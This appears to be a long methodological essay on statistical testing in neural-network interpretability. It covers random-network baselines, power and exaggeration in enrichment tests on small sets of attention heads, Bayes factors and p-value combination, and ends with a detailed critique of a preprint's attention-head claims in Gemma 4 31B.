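Testing a third head only on artificial sentences would have produced a convincing but incomplete label. The team wrote 185 such sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Yet some of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out.

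Ablation doesn't solve this problem. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible. They add that such heads seem to become more common in larger models.

In the worked example, the researcher should therefore say what text her copying labels came from. If she used repeated random tokens, her count of three out of five describes how the heads behave on that kind of text. She can label the heads again on ordinary text and report both counts. Relabeling is especially important if she also used repetitive prompts to select the group, because the enrichment might exist only on such prompts.

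### Would an untrained network give the same result?

In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons, found some in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

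*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It defines a dead salmon as an explanation that an analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, activity inside a BERT model with random weights correlates with whether a film review is positive or negative. A correction for multiple testing would remove that result, but it wouldn't remove effects that are large compared with guessing and no larger than those a random network produces.

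The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised networks:

1. Choose a statistic for how well the explanation fits, such as a classifier's accuracy on new data.
2. Run the method on the trained network and compute the statistic.
3. Create a randomised version of the network, run the entire method again, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 for B randomised networks.
5. Calculate the p-value with the plus-one formula, from the number of randomised networks that do at least as well as the trained one.

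The paper suggests several ways to randomise, which suit different questions:

| What is randomised | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The network's design | Did training produce the result? |
| The weights of some blocks of layers | The other weights | Did those blocks contribute? |
| The directions of the activity vectors, by a random rotation | Distances between the vectors | Do particular neurons matter? |
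| Nothing, but the network is only partly trained | Whatever it had learned by then | Did the result appear later in training? |
| The labels | The whole trained network | Are the labels related to the network's activity at all? |

Three experiments apply the test to *probes*, simple models trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. Each experiment compares a trained network with 100 randomised ones.

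The first used 1,000 film reviews and trained a probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether a review was positive. Every probe did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of networks with random weights. The advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, though, so the result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment.

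The second experiment predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. All layers looked informative compared with guessing, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activity in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The randomised versions kept the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) but randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model ended up about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, which is good evidence that its layers add geographical information, although much of what the probes detected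 was already in the embeddings.

### Which claims need a random network?

Shuffling the copying labels among the 144 heads tests whether the group has more copying heads than other groups in the same trained network. Randomising the weights tests whether training produced the result. Either test can give a small p-value when the other doesn't.

Suppose the researcher's selection score and her copying score both favour heads that attend to nearby tokens. Three of the five heads in the group could then be copying heads, giving a p-value of 0.014 when she shuffles the labels. But if she labelled the top 18 heads in each random network as copying heads and selected five heads by the same method, she might often find three copying heads there too. The enrichment would be real, but it would not depend on what the network had learned.

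Suppose every head in the trained network copies and no head in the random networks does. The group would score higher than all the random networks, even though copying heads are no more common in it than in the rest of the trained network.

An enrichment claim needs label shuffling or an equivalent exact test. A claim that the network *learned* to concentrate copying in these heads also needs a comparison with untrained networks. The Bloom filter preprint reports a simple version of this comparison, which found no such heads in an untrained GPT-2 small.

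### When a random network is a poor baseline

A random network can be a strong baseline because random layers still pass on information about which tokens are in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may still carry part-of-speech information, because the test measures only what training added. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

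Passing the test doesn't establish which heads should be labelled either. The paper gives a small example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input, so a labelling rule based on single ablations would miss both. A search for the smallest circuit that works would find only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Forcing either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, so this experiment identifies both.

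The opposite problem occurs when a random network gives nothing to compare. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), an early study of five transformers trained on proteins, with amino acids as tokens, ran into this problem. It counted an attention weight as strong if it exceeded 0.3, then measured the share of each head's strong attention that linked amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Such contacts make up 1.3% of all pairs, but they received between 44.5% and 63.2% of the strong attention from the best head in each model. Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of positions, but they received about half of the strong attention from the best head in four of the five models.

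Vig and colleagues first planned to compare these results with those from a model with random weights and a model trained on shuffled proteins. Neither model had any attention weights above 0.3, so there were no shares to calculate. They concluded that strong attention doesn't arise by chance, but that they could learn nothing from this about where the attention goes.

The same problem would arise for the invented group if "copying" meant scoring above a fixed threshold. Random networks might contain no copying heads, in which case any group with even one would have more than any of those networks.

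Vig's team instead kept the trained model and shuffled each token's attention weights among the positions it could attend to, separately for every head. This randomises the attention's targets but preserves how concentrated it is. In the model they studied most closely, the head most focused on the amino acid proline directed 98.3% of its strong attention to proline, compared with 7.6% for the best head after shuffling. For glutamine, the best head's share was higher after shuffling (9.2%) than before (7.1%).

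The shuffled results also show that a property's overall frequency can be too low a baseline for the best of 144 heads. Cysteine makes up only 1.3% of amino acids, but one head still gave cysteine 9.3% of its strong attention after shuffling. The same head had the highest share before shuffling, at 83.2%. Its strong attention probably occurs mainly in proteins that are rich in cysteine, and shuffling within each protein doesn't change the protein's proportion of cysteine.

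Shuffling doesn't preserve distance along the chain, however. Amino acids closer together along the chain are more likely to touch, so a head that always attended eight positions back could beat shuffled attention on contacts without detecting anything about how the protein folds. A fairer test for contacts would compare each strongly attended pair with other pairs the same distance apart along the chain.

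## How much can a group of five heads show?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. In the worked example, the whole-network test needs at least three copying heads out of five. If each pick has a chance q of being a copying head, the binomial distribution gives the power:

power = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| True rate (q) | True enrichment ratio | Power | Average ratio among significant results |
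|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 10% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 32% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 68% | 5.8 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 94% | 6.6 |

A method that doubled the rate of copying heads would be useful, but this test would miss the effect nine times out of ten. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which here requires a true rate of about 67%, more than five times the baseline.

The layer-matched test has even less power, because its result is significant only if all five heads are copying heads. If the method picked copying heads 60% of the time, that would happen 8% of the time. The method's rate would have to be 96% for the test to have 80% power. The layer-matched p-value of 0.33 is therefore only weak evidence against the method.

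### How many heads would be enough?

A normal approximation gives the group size needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the true rate:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a doubling from 12.5% to 25%, the formula gives an n of about 53 heads, more than a third of the network. The formula treats the picks as independent, but a group that large would use up much of the pool. Allowing for this reduces the number to about 36 heads, still a quarter of the network.

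The power of a test on five heads depends heavily on the assumed true rate. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend taking a range of plausible effects from outside the study. They warn that using the study's own estimate is circular, because a small study can only reach significance with a large estimate. Assuming the observed rate of 60% gives a power of 68%, which makes the test look reasonable. If the true ratio were 1.3, as for Pinier's repetition heads, the power would be 3%.

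### Significant results exaggerate

The smallest significant count is three out of five, so any significant result has an observed enrichment ratio of at least 4.8. If the true ratio is 2, every significant result overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4, and the average factor is 2.5. This happens even if researchers do nothing wrong in their tests, as long as they publish only the significant groups.

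Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the *exaggeration ratio*. For normally distributed estimates, it is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem below about 50%. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any real difference was well under one percentage point. Even if the difference were a full point, significant estimates from a survey of this size would average about eight times its true size, and 19% would be in the wrong direction.

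*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* measured the exaggeration by drawing small samples from a larger dataset of brain recordings. With 30 people, power was about 10%, the same as for a doubling in the invented group. Of the features that reached significance, 98.6% had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The study used a squared measure of effect size, so a factor of five corresponds to a little over two on an unsquared scale.

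Low power is common in neuroscience. Button and colleagues (2013) put the median power of the field's studies at 21%, according to *Power-up*, a later reanalysis of their data. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* reports that their median for brain imaging was 8%. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, examined 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience and found a median standardised effect of 0.93 for significant results and 0.24 for nonsignificant ones. Some of that gap must reflect real differences between effects, but selecting results for significance would also produce such a gap.

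Researchers sometimes treat a significant result from a low-powered test as especially impressive. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". When power is low, chance and flexible analysis account for a larger share of the significant results.

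Statisticians disagree about whether the exaggeration ratio is the best way to convey the problem. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, would rather teach people about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant. Gelman replied that he still recommends regular use of the exaggeration ratio, though he rarely needs it himself because he rarely selects results by significance. For a group of five heads, I'd report the critical ratio of 4.8 because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect.

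### A non-significant result says little

Suppose the method picks copying heads either at the baseline rate or at twice that rate. The result would be non-significant about 98% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so a non-significant result should reduce the odds of a doubling by only about 9%. Even finding no copying heads in the group would only roughly halve the odds, since this happens 51% of the time at the baseline rate and 24% at double that rate.

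Low power does not justify claiming the effect. Gelman and Carlin agree with critics who say that researchers use low power to excuse results that failed to reach significance. If two of the five heads copy, the researcher has little evidence for or against her method, and she should state this in her paper.

### The Bayesian reading

To calculate the probability that the null hypothesis is true, we need to know how well each hypothesis predicts the data and how plausible each was beforehand. A p-value doesn't give this probability.

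The *Bayes factor* covers the first part. It is the probability of the observed count if the method's rate differs from the baseline, divided by its probability if the rate equals the baseline. At a rate of 12.5%, the probability of exactly three copying heads out of five is 0.015. The other hypothesis doesn't specify a rate, so we have to average over the possible rates. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible, the six possible counts are equally likely, and each has a probability of 1/6:

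Bayes factor = (1/6) / 0.015 = 11

We then multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor. Suppose that, among properties like the one being tested, one is enriched for every 20 that aren't. The odds of a real difference then rise from 1:20 to about 11:20, a probability of 36%. With even prior odds, the probability would be 92%.

The beta-binomial calculation in the bootstrap section also used a uniform prior, and it gave a 99.7% chance that the method beats the baseline. But it put no special weight on the possibility that the rate is exactly the baseline, whereas the prior here makes that possibility 20 times as likely as a real difference.

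The Bayes factor also depends on the rates we consider plausible for a method that isn't at the baseline:

| Rates considered plausible | Bayes factor | Probability of a real difference, from prior odds of 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 11 | 36% |
| 12.5% to 37.5%, all equally likely | 6.4 | 24% |
| Exactly 25% | 5.9 | 23% |
| Beta(1, 7), with an average of 12.5% | 2.4 | 11% |
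| Exactly 60% | 23 | 54% |

The last row is an upper limit. Three out of five is most likely when the rate is 60%, so no choice of plausible rates can give a Bayes factor above 23. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 20 can't get much beyond an even chance from this group.

Changing the baseline matters more than changing the prior. In layers 5 and 6, 41.7% of heads copy, so under the baseline hypothesis the probability that exactly three out of five heads copy is 0.25. With the uniform prior, the Bayes factor is then about 0.7, which slightly favours no difference.

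A simpler calculation uses only the fact that the result was significant. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula for the share of significant results that reflect real effects, where R is the prior odds and α the false-positive rate:

share = power × R / (power × R + α)

With R = 1/20 and the test's actual false-positive rate of 1.4%, the share of significant findings that are real is 27% if real effects double the property's frequency and 53% if they raise it to 40%. Low power therefore makes a significant finding less credible as well as harder to get.

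P-values are still worth reporting for practical reasons. Most readers know them, and papers that use Bayes factors often reduce them to thresholds, such as 10 for weak evidence and 100 for strong, which loses most of the benefit. Gelman, in his reply to Lakens, says he rarely uses p-values or Bayes factors because he is rarely interested in whether data depart from a null hypothesis. For five heads, I'd make the count, the baseline rate and the exact p-value the main result, since a reader can work out the Bayes factor for any prior from the first two. But a paper that calls the enrichment "established" because p = 0.014 should state the prior odds it assumes.

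### Using the whole ranking

A permutation test on the group's mean score uses more information than the yes-or-no labels, and so does a test on ranks. Suppose the group's five heads rank 2nd, 5th, 11th, 24th and 40th of the 144 by copying score. The first three are copying heads, because the label goes to the top 18.

A *rank-sum test* (equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test) adds up the group's ranks and compares the total with the totals for random groups. These five ranks add up to 82, while random groups of five average 362.5. About 163,000 of the 481 million possible groups have a total of 82 or less, so p = 0.0003. The usual normal approximation gives 0.001, about three times too large.

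Using ranks doesn't always give stronger evidence than counting. If the five heads ranked 15th, 16th, 18th, 90th and 120th, the count would still be three and its p-value still 0.014, but the rank-sum p-value would be about 0.13.

Ranks are especially useful with layer matching. The count can't give a layer-matched p-value below 0.007, but a test that shuffles the graded scores within each layer can give one as low as 1/14,520.

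Biologists use a related method, which Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) introduced in its current form in *Gene set enrichment analysis*. They had found that a set of energy-producing genes was less active in the muscle of diabetics, although the average decrease per gene was only 20%. Shifts that small are easy to miss one gene at a time. Applied to heads, the method would work like this:

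1. Rank all 144 heads by copying score.
2. Go down the list from the top, keeping a running total that starts at zero.
3. Add to the total at each head in the group, and subtract from it at each head outside the group.
4. Take the total's largest distance from zero as the *enrichment score*.
5. Compare this score with the scores from shuffled data.

In the simplest version, each of the five group heads adds 1/5 to a running total and each of the other 139 subtracts 1/139. If the group heads rank 2nd, 5th, 11th, 24th and 40th, the total peaks at the 40th head, at 1 − 35/139 = 0.75. About 0.14% of random groups of five peak at least that high, so p ≈ 0.0014.

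The simple version can also give a low p-value to a group that clusters in the middle of the list. Five heads ranked 50th to 54th, none of them a copying head, would have a p-value of 0.009. Subramanian and colleagues found the same fault in their earlier version and corrected it by giving larger steps to genes more strongly associated with the condition. In a comparison of male and female cells, this change raised the p-value of one such mid-list set from 0.023 to 0.54 and lowered the p-value of a truly enriched set from 0.007 to below 0.001.

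Choosing what to shuffle is harder for heads than for genes. Subramanian and colleagues shuffle the patients' labels, which leaves the correlations between genes intact. They allow shuffling genes when there are too few patients, but warn that this can produce false positives and recommend it only for generating hypotheses. For heads, the closest equivalent of patients would be prompts, but shuffling which prompts contain a repetition would test a self-contained null hypothesis, that no head copies at all. An enrichment claim is competitive, meaning that it compares the group with other heads, so the researcher has to shuffle heads.

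Running-sum tests are also designed for larger sets. *Genome-wide transcriptional analysis of T cell activation reveals differential gene expression*, for example, excluded gene sets with fewer than 15 members. For five heads, the rank-sum test is simpler and doesn't have the mid-list problem.

### Combining several networks

The other way to get more heads is to study more networks. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 53 heads, or roughly 11 networks with a group of five in each.

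Suppose the researcher applies her method to three separately trained networks with the same layout as the invented one. The groups contain three, four and four copying heads, so the layer-matched p-values are 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08. None is significant. There are two standard ways to combine k p-values:

- *Fisher's method* (not to be confused with Fisher's exact test) adds up their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If every null hypothesis is true, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.
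- *Stouffer's method* converts each p-value to a z-score, adds up the z-scores and divides by √k. If every null hypothesis is true, the result follows the standard normal distribution.

Fisher's statistic here is −2 × (ln 0.335 + ln 0.079 + ln 0.079) = 12.3, with 6 degrees of freedom. Stouffer's is (0.43 + 1.41 + 1.41) / √3 = 1.88. But the researcher also has the counts, so she can calculate directly how often three layer-matched groups would contain at least 11 copying heads between them:

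| Method | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.055 |
| Stouffer | 0.030 |
| Stouffer, with mid-p values | 0.007 |
| Exact, for 11 copying heads out of 15 | 0.008 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, the two standard ones, do badly because they assume that a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. A count out of five allows only six p-values, which are too large on average, and the excess builds up over several networks. The mid-p correction removes most of it. When the counts are available, it's best to add them up and calculate the exact probability. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods are for cases where a paper reports only p-values or each network needed a different statistic.

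Fisher's method also gives more weight to a single very small p-value than Stouffer's does. If two networks give p-values of 0.0001 and 0.9, the combined p-value is 0.0009 with Fisher's method and 0.042 with Stouffer's. In both methods, the null hypothesis is that none of the networks is enriched, so a small combined p-value could come from a single network. The researcher should therefore report each network's result too.

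All of these calculations require independent results. Networks trained from different random seeds provide them, at least for claims about that design and training data. A base model and its instruction-tuned version don't, because they share most of their weights. In the extreme case, entering one result with a p-value of 0.08 three times gives a Fisher p-value of 0.019 without any new information. The researcher must also include every network she tried, even those where the method found nothing.

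### Adding a causal measurement

Another measurement of the same five heads can also help, if it shares no data with the label. *Borrowed Geometry* scored the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, for copying on 95 English sentences, and 38 scored at least 1.5 times the average. Separately, it trained small input and output layers around the frozen heads to do four non-language tasks, such as copying bit strings and adding binary numbers, and then zeroed each head in turn.

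Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task, and four of the five were among the 38 high-copying heads. The baseline rate is 38/192 = 19.8%, so the enrichment ratio is 4.0 and the hypergeometric p-value is 0.006. The preprint's headline p-value of 0.0013 comes from a calculation that excludes the fifth head, which ranked 114th for copying. I'd use 0.006, because the fifth head met the same standard of importance as the others.

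The copying score couldn't have determined the ablation results, so this test could have failed. But three of the four matching heads are in the same layer. The preprint's permutation tests shuffle scores across all six layers, so the heads' shared layer could explain some of the overlap.

The author then tested one of the four heads on a simulated robot task. Zeroing it reduced the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing a low-copying head in the same layer reduced it to 46.7%, so the first drop was 3.2 times as large. When he trained the robot controller with five different seeds, zeroing the high-copying head reduced success more every time (p = 0.039), but the average ratio was only 1.82. The original run had the highest ratio of the five, and the other four must have averaged about 1.5, a decrease to be expected when a striking first result is repeated.

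The five runs all used the same frozen language model, so they support the claim about this head's role in the robot task but count as only one network for the enrichment claim.

Combining the 0.006 and the 0.039 with Fisher's method would be a mistake. The head for the second test was chosen partly because of its result in the first, and the two tests address different claims. A small combined p-value would be evidence that either the heads are enriched or one of them matters for the robot task, but it wouldn't show which.

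## How does a published claim fare under these tests?

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, May 2026) claims that four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B match and copy words in English text, and do the same kind of work in tasks that involve no language. The preprint is useful to check in full because it reports most of the numbers a reader needs, including several that count against its claim.

### Two measurements of 192 heads

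The model has 60 layers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Bektursun studied layers 24 to 29, which have 32 heads each.

The text-copying score measures how much a head attends to tokens that match the current one. The high scorers are the 38 of the 192 heads that score at least 1.5 times the average.

The four ablation tasks, each with its own small trained interface around the frozen layers, were:

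- copying a string of bits
- associative recall, which means returning the item that was paired with a cue
- Rule 90, which updates a row of cells so that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1
- adding binary numbers

Ablation damage is the increase in the share of wrong output bits, which is 0.5 for guessing. The most important heads were:

| Task | Largest increase in error | Second largest |
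|---|---|---|
| Copying | 27.28 (+0.244) | 26.28 (+0.221) |
| Associative recall | 27.2 (+0.097) | none listed |
| Rule 90 | 27.3 (+0.221) | 28.2 (+0.122) |
| Addition | 27.28 (+0.215) | 27.3 (+0.172) |

The table has seven entries but only five distinct heads. Four of them have high copying scores: 26.28 (head 28 in layer 26) scores 3.7 times the average, 27.28 scores 2.6 times, and 27.2 and 27.3 each score 1.7 times. The fifth, 28.2, ranks 114th for copying.

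The preprint's headline p-value is the chance that four random heads would all be among the 38 high scorers:

p = C(38, 4) / C(192, 4) = 73,815 / 54,870,480 = 0.0013

### Four out of four, or four out of five?

The arithmetic is correct, but the analysis is circular because Bektursun named these four heads for passing both criteria, one of which was the score being tested. A group chosen this way contains only high scorers, whatever the data. If only two of the five leading heads had scored high for copying, the group would have been those two, and the same formula would have given C(38, 2) / C(192, 2) = 0.038. Yet five random heads include two or more high scorers 26% of the time.

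The p-value of 0.006 given earlier avoids this problem by counting all five heads that led an ablation ranking:

p = (73,815 × 154 + 501,942) / 2,063,130,048 = 0.006

The preprint also reports this figure, although its abstract gives only the smaller one. Counting only the top head for each task leaves three distinct heads, all high scorers, and gives p = 0.007, so it makes little difference whether one or two heads are counted per task.

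A section on base rates gives a much weaker result, 6.9%. Its comparison pool is the head–task pairs in which ablation did substantial damage. Bektursun takes text copying to be the main function in 41% of these pairs and cubes that share because there are three top heads. But the appendix counts 24 copying pairs, which is 17% of all 141 pairs, or 36% of the 67 pairs with a single clear function. Cubing those shares gives 0.5% and 4.6%.

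The wider claim is also in question. The 17% is below the 19.8% of all heads that are high scorers, so copying heads might be no more common among the important pairs than anywhere else. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the 24 pairs exclude heads that scored high on several measures. Counting how many of the important heads are among the 38 could resolve this.

### The cut-off for a high score

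The preprint repeats its calculation with different numbers of heads labelled as high scorers. The last column below makes the same calculation for all five leading heads:

| Heads labelled high scorers | Named heads among them | p-value, four heads | p-value, five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
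| 38 | 4 | 0.0013 | 0.006 |

Labelling 31 heads instead of 30 makes the four-head p-value 22 times smaller, because head 27.2, one of the four, ranks 31st. The headline p-value therefore depends heavily on a cut-off that just includes that head.

A rank-sum test needs no cut-off. The p-values in the table imply that the five heads rank 4th, somewhere from 16th to 20th, somewhere from 21st to 30th, 31st and 114th, so their ranks add up to between 186 and 199. The average total for random groups of five is 482.5, and only 0.6% to 0.9% of such groups have a total this low. The association therefore remains without the cut-off, although the cut-off exaggerated the evidence in the four-head calculation.

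### The permutation tests

Bektursun measured eight attention scores for each head. Three of them, for text copying, induction, and attention to the previous token, account for most of the heads with one clear function. The preprint reports several permutation tests that allow for the choice of score, and the widest gives p = 0.013, ten times the headline p-value.

Puzzlingly, the second variant has the same p-value as the first, even though it allows three scores instead of one. Extra scores give random groups more ways to succeed, so the p-value should rise. If 38 heads were labelled at random for each score, independently of the others, about 93 heads would have at least one label, and there would be a 5.3% chance that four random heads all had a label. Even if all four heads had to share the same label, the p-value would roughly triple, to 0.004.

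The p-value could stay the same if almost no heads qualified under the other two scores. That seems unlikely, because the appendix lists 22 important pairs as induction and 15 as attention to the previous token, close to the 24 for copying. Perhaps the code for the second variant still tested only the copying score, or its rule for a match was narrower than described. Anyone with the 192 rows of scores could check by rerunning the test.

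A simpler correction gives a result similar to that of the widest variant. Multiplying the five-head p-value by three, for the three main scores, gives 0.017, and multiplying it by eight gives 0.046. The association remains significant at the 0.05 level after both corrections, but only barely after the second.

### All four heads are in two layers

Head 26.28 is in layer 26 and the other three named heads are in layer 27. The permutation tests shuffle scores across all six layers, so the heads' location could explain some of the overlap.

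How much this matters depends on how many of the 38 high scorers are in each layer. With invented counts of 10 in layer 26 and 14 in layer 27, a layer-matched draw would consist entirely of high scorers with probability:

p = 10/32 × C(14, 3) / C(32, 3) = 0.023

If the counts were 6 and 7 instead, close to an even spread over the six layers, the result would be 0.0013, the same as the headline figure. The calculation for five heads also needs a count for layer 28. If that layer had 4 high scorers (also an invented count), five layer-matched heads would include at least four high scorers 4.2% of the time.

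Two of the named heads, 27.2 and 27.3, may also be related. Raschka reports that the model's local layers, which attend only to nearby text, have 16 key-value heads. A third-party copy of the model's configuration on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 32 attention heads per layer, so the heads in a local layer share keys and values in pairs. If the preprint numbers heads from zero, as most code does, 27.2 and 27.3 are one of these pairs. Their copying scores are nearly identical, at 0.239 and 0.244.

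The two heads aren't duplicates, since each ranks first for a different task, but counting them as two independent matches is generous. Treating them as one head leaves three matches out of four, which gives a p-value of about 0.025 across the whole slice, or 0.09 with the invented layer counts. Neither is a proper estimate, because the first ignores layers and the second uses made-up numbers, but they show that reasonable corrections could move the result to either side of 0.05.

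### Did the ablation remove the right heads?

The preprint gives head widths of 168 and 256, whereas the configuration lists 256 for local layers and 512 for the others. Dividing the model's embedding width, 5,376, by 32 heads gives 168. Many transformers set head width this way, but according to the configuration this one doesn't.

The discrepancy may be only an error in the description. But if the ablation code used a head width of 168, it zeroed the wrong numbers. The outputs of a layer's heads are stored side by side, so an attempt to zero head 28 would remove positions 4,704 to 4,871. With the correct width, most of those belong to head 18. The preprint would then have compared one head's copying score with the damage from removing part of another, and no permutation test could detect that. Huang found a comparable fault in existing GPT-2 code, so the ablation code is worth the few minutes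 it would take to check.

### The causal follow-up

The follow-up on a simulated robot task tested head 26.28, which had placed only second in one of the rankings. Zeroing it did 3.2 times as much damage as zeroing a low-copying head in the same layer. The robot succeeded in 3 of 30 trials with head 26.28 zeroed and in 14 of 30 with the other head zeroed. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.002 for that difference, but this accounts only for random variation between trials, for one trained controller and one control head.

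Two larger checks weaken the result. When Bektursun zeroed each head in layer 26, head 26.28 ranked fourth of 32 for damage. A randomly chosen head would rank fourth or higher one time in eight, so head 26.28 is important but not exceptional in its layer. Ablating high-copying heads in this layer also tended to do less damage, which counts against copying as the reason heads matter for this task.

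The comparison across five training seeds (p = 0.039) includes the original run, whose striking result prompted the repeat. The other four runs give mild support for an effect. In all four, the head that matters more is the same one as in the original run, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each head were equally likely to matter more.

The preprint lists other negative results:

- The four heads alone were not enough to perform any of the tasks.
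- Moving a single head's activity from one input to another didn't transfer the information needed for matching.
- Two other control tasks relied on layer 24, which contains none of the four heads, and ablating individual heads revealed no specific effect there.

The first of these is unsurprising because many heads contribute. Zeroing a head raised the error by more than 0.05 for 42 of the 192 heads on copying and 70 on addition. Only associative recall depended on a single head to that extent. The failed transfer weakens the claim that the heads perform the same computation in both settings more, because moving the activity of a head that carried the result of a match should have transferred that result. But the match might be spread over several heads, and then moving one head's activity would not be enough.

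### Was the ability borrowed from language?

Bektursun compared Gemma with a frozen transformer that had random weights. On long strings, the random network got 28% to 31% of bits wrong in the copying task, compared with 18% for Gemma, and barely beat guessing on Rule 90. Gemma's trained weights evidently help with these tasks, but a comparison of performance doesn't show whether training caused the overlap between copying scores and ablation damage.

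It is also doubtful that the heads learned to match repeated items from language alone. The abstract says that the weights were trained "exclusively on text", but Google's description of the pre-training data for Gemma 4 includes images and audio. Raschka notes that the 31B model accepts images, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents the whole family as multimodal. This discrepancy does not affect the enrichment calculation, which needs only the scores on English sentences.

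The tasks make some overlap likely. Bektursun acknowledges that they come from a tradition of tests that overlap with copying, induction and attention to the previous token. Heads that attend to matching words would probably be of some use for copying bits. This makes real enrichment more plausible in advance, but a positive result is less informative about how far the heads' abilities extend.

### What survives, and what would settle the rest

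The tests support a narrower claim than the headline, which is that the five heads that led the ablation rankings include more high text-copying heads than five random heads from the same six layers would. A p-value of 0.006 is fair if the copying score was chosen in advance, but 0.013 to 0.017 is fairer if other scores would also have counted. Both the claim and the p-values depend on the ablation having removed the intended heads. There is no evidence that copying matters within a layer for the four symbol tasks, and the evidence from the robot task points against it.

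The most useful additional analysis would need no new experiments. Bektursun already has a copying score for each of the 192 heads and the damage from zeroing each head on every task, but the main test uses only the top five heads. A better test would correlate score with damage within each layer, then shuffle the scores within layers, keeping heads with shared keys and values together as a check. Using the same shuffle for all four tasks and keeping the largest correlation each time would correct for having four chances to find one. If the correlation remained, differences between layers could not explain the overlap. If it disappeared, the preprint could claim at most that both measurements tend to be higher in the same layers.

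New training runs of the interface would show whether the same heads consistently rank highest. A claim about language models in general would also require tests on other models. The preprint suggests Qwen 3 32B, but says a null result there would not falsify the claim, because a weaker model of similar size might store its abilities less cleanly. Before running that replication, Bektursun should specify a result on some model that *would* count against the claim.
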